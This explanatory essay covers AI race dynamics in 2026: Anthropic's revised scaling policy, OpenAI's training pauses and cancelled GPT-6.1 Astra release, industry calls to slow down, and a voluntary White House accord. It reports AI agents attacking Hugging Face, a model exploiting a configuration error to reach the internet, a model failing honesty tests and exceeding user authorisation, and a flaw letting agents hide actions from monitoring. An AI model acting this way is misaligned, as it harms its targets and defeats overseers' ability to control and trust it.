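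States have some reasons to be more careful than companies. A government can't escape a catastrophe through bankruptcy, and in some countries it answers to the people who would be hurt. But a government that counts only its own citizens leaves out most of the harm from a global disaster. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the United States counted only American deaths, it would ignore about 96 per cent of the total.

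Secrecy makes restraint between states harder. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would also make public debate about the risks more difficult. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two could pace themselves without trusting each other, provided that each feared a disaster enough and could quickly see when the other sped up. This restraint would fail if either thought disaster unlikely, even if each could inspect the other perfectly.

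### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the case in which every team knows everyone's capability and the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Competition explains the change better than the cost of AI or a new view of its dangers does, and Anthropic gave up no revenue by making it.

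OpenAI has twice paused some of its model training. In August it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after cutting off the models' internet access, using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

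The reason for both pauses was danger, not cost, and they were cheap. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing this year, so even if half of its computing had stood idle for two weeks, it would have wasted only about $1 billion. The pauses may have delayed later models, but they didn't take an existing product away from customers.

The clearest case of a company giving up expected revenue is OpenAI's cancellation of the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 would have earned, but if it had raised OpenAI's annualised revenue by a fifth, or $10 billion, a six-week delay would have cost about $1.2 billion in sales,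 roughly a ninth of the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter.

Even in this case, OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason for its decision. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Businesses would not want a model with those faults. The decision shows that a leading developer will accept a delay of some weeks when a dangerous model is also a poor product. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do with a profitable model that posed a danger mainly to other people.

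### Calls to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh describe both the essay and the letter.

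According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security. That delay may have cost Meta some revenue, but the essay, the letter and the statements of support had no direct cost for the people who made them.

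Company leaders who call for a slowdown while continuing to build may be sincere. In the two-company example, each company would prefer that both stay out, but enters anyway because it can't control the other. However, a company that wanted the government to shut out newcomers might make the same public statements. A leader's support for a binding rule that burdened their own company more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

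President Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

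Gan concluded that the accord would not slow the race, though better safety work could still reduce the danger. If every developer in his model raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the developers didn't respond to the lower danger by putting even more of their computing into capability research. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

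Since October the leading companies have acted more like competitors than partners in a slowdown. OpenAI has resumed training, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The largest hyperscalers have also kept up their heavy capital spending.

There has been some progress on inspection. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes. An agreement to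 slow down would need inspectors who could check such claims at every leading developer, including those in other countries.
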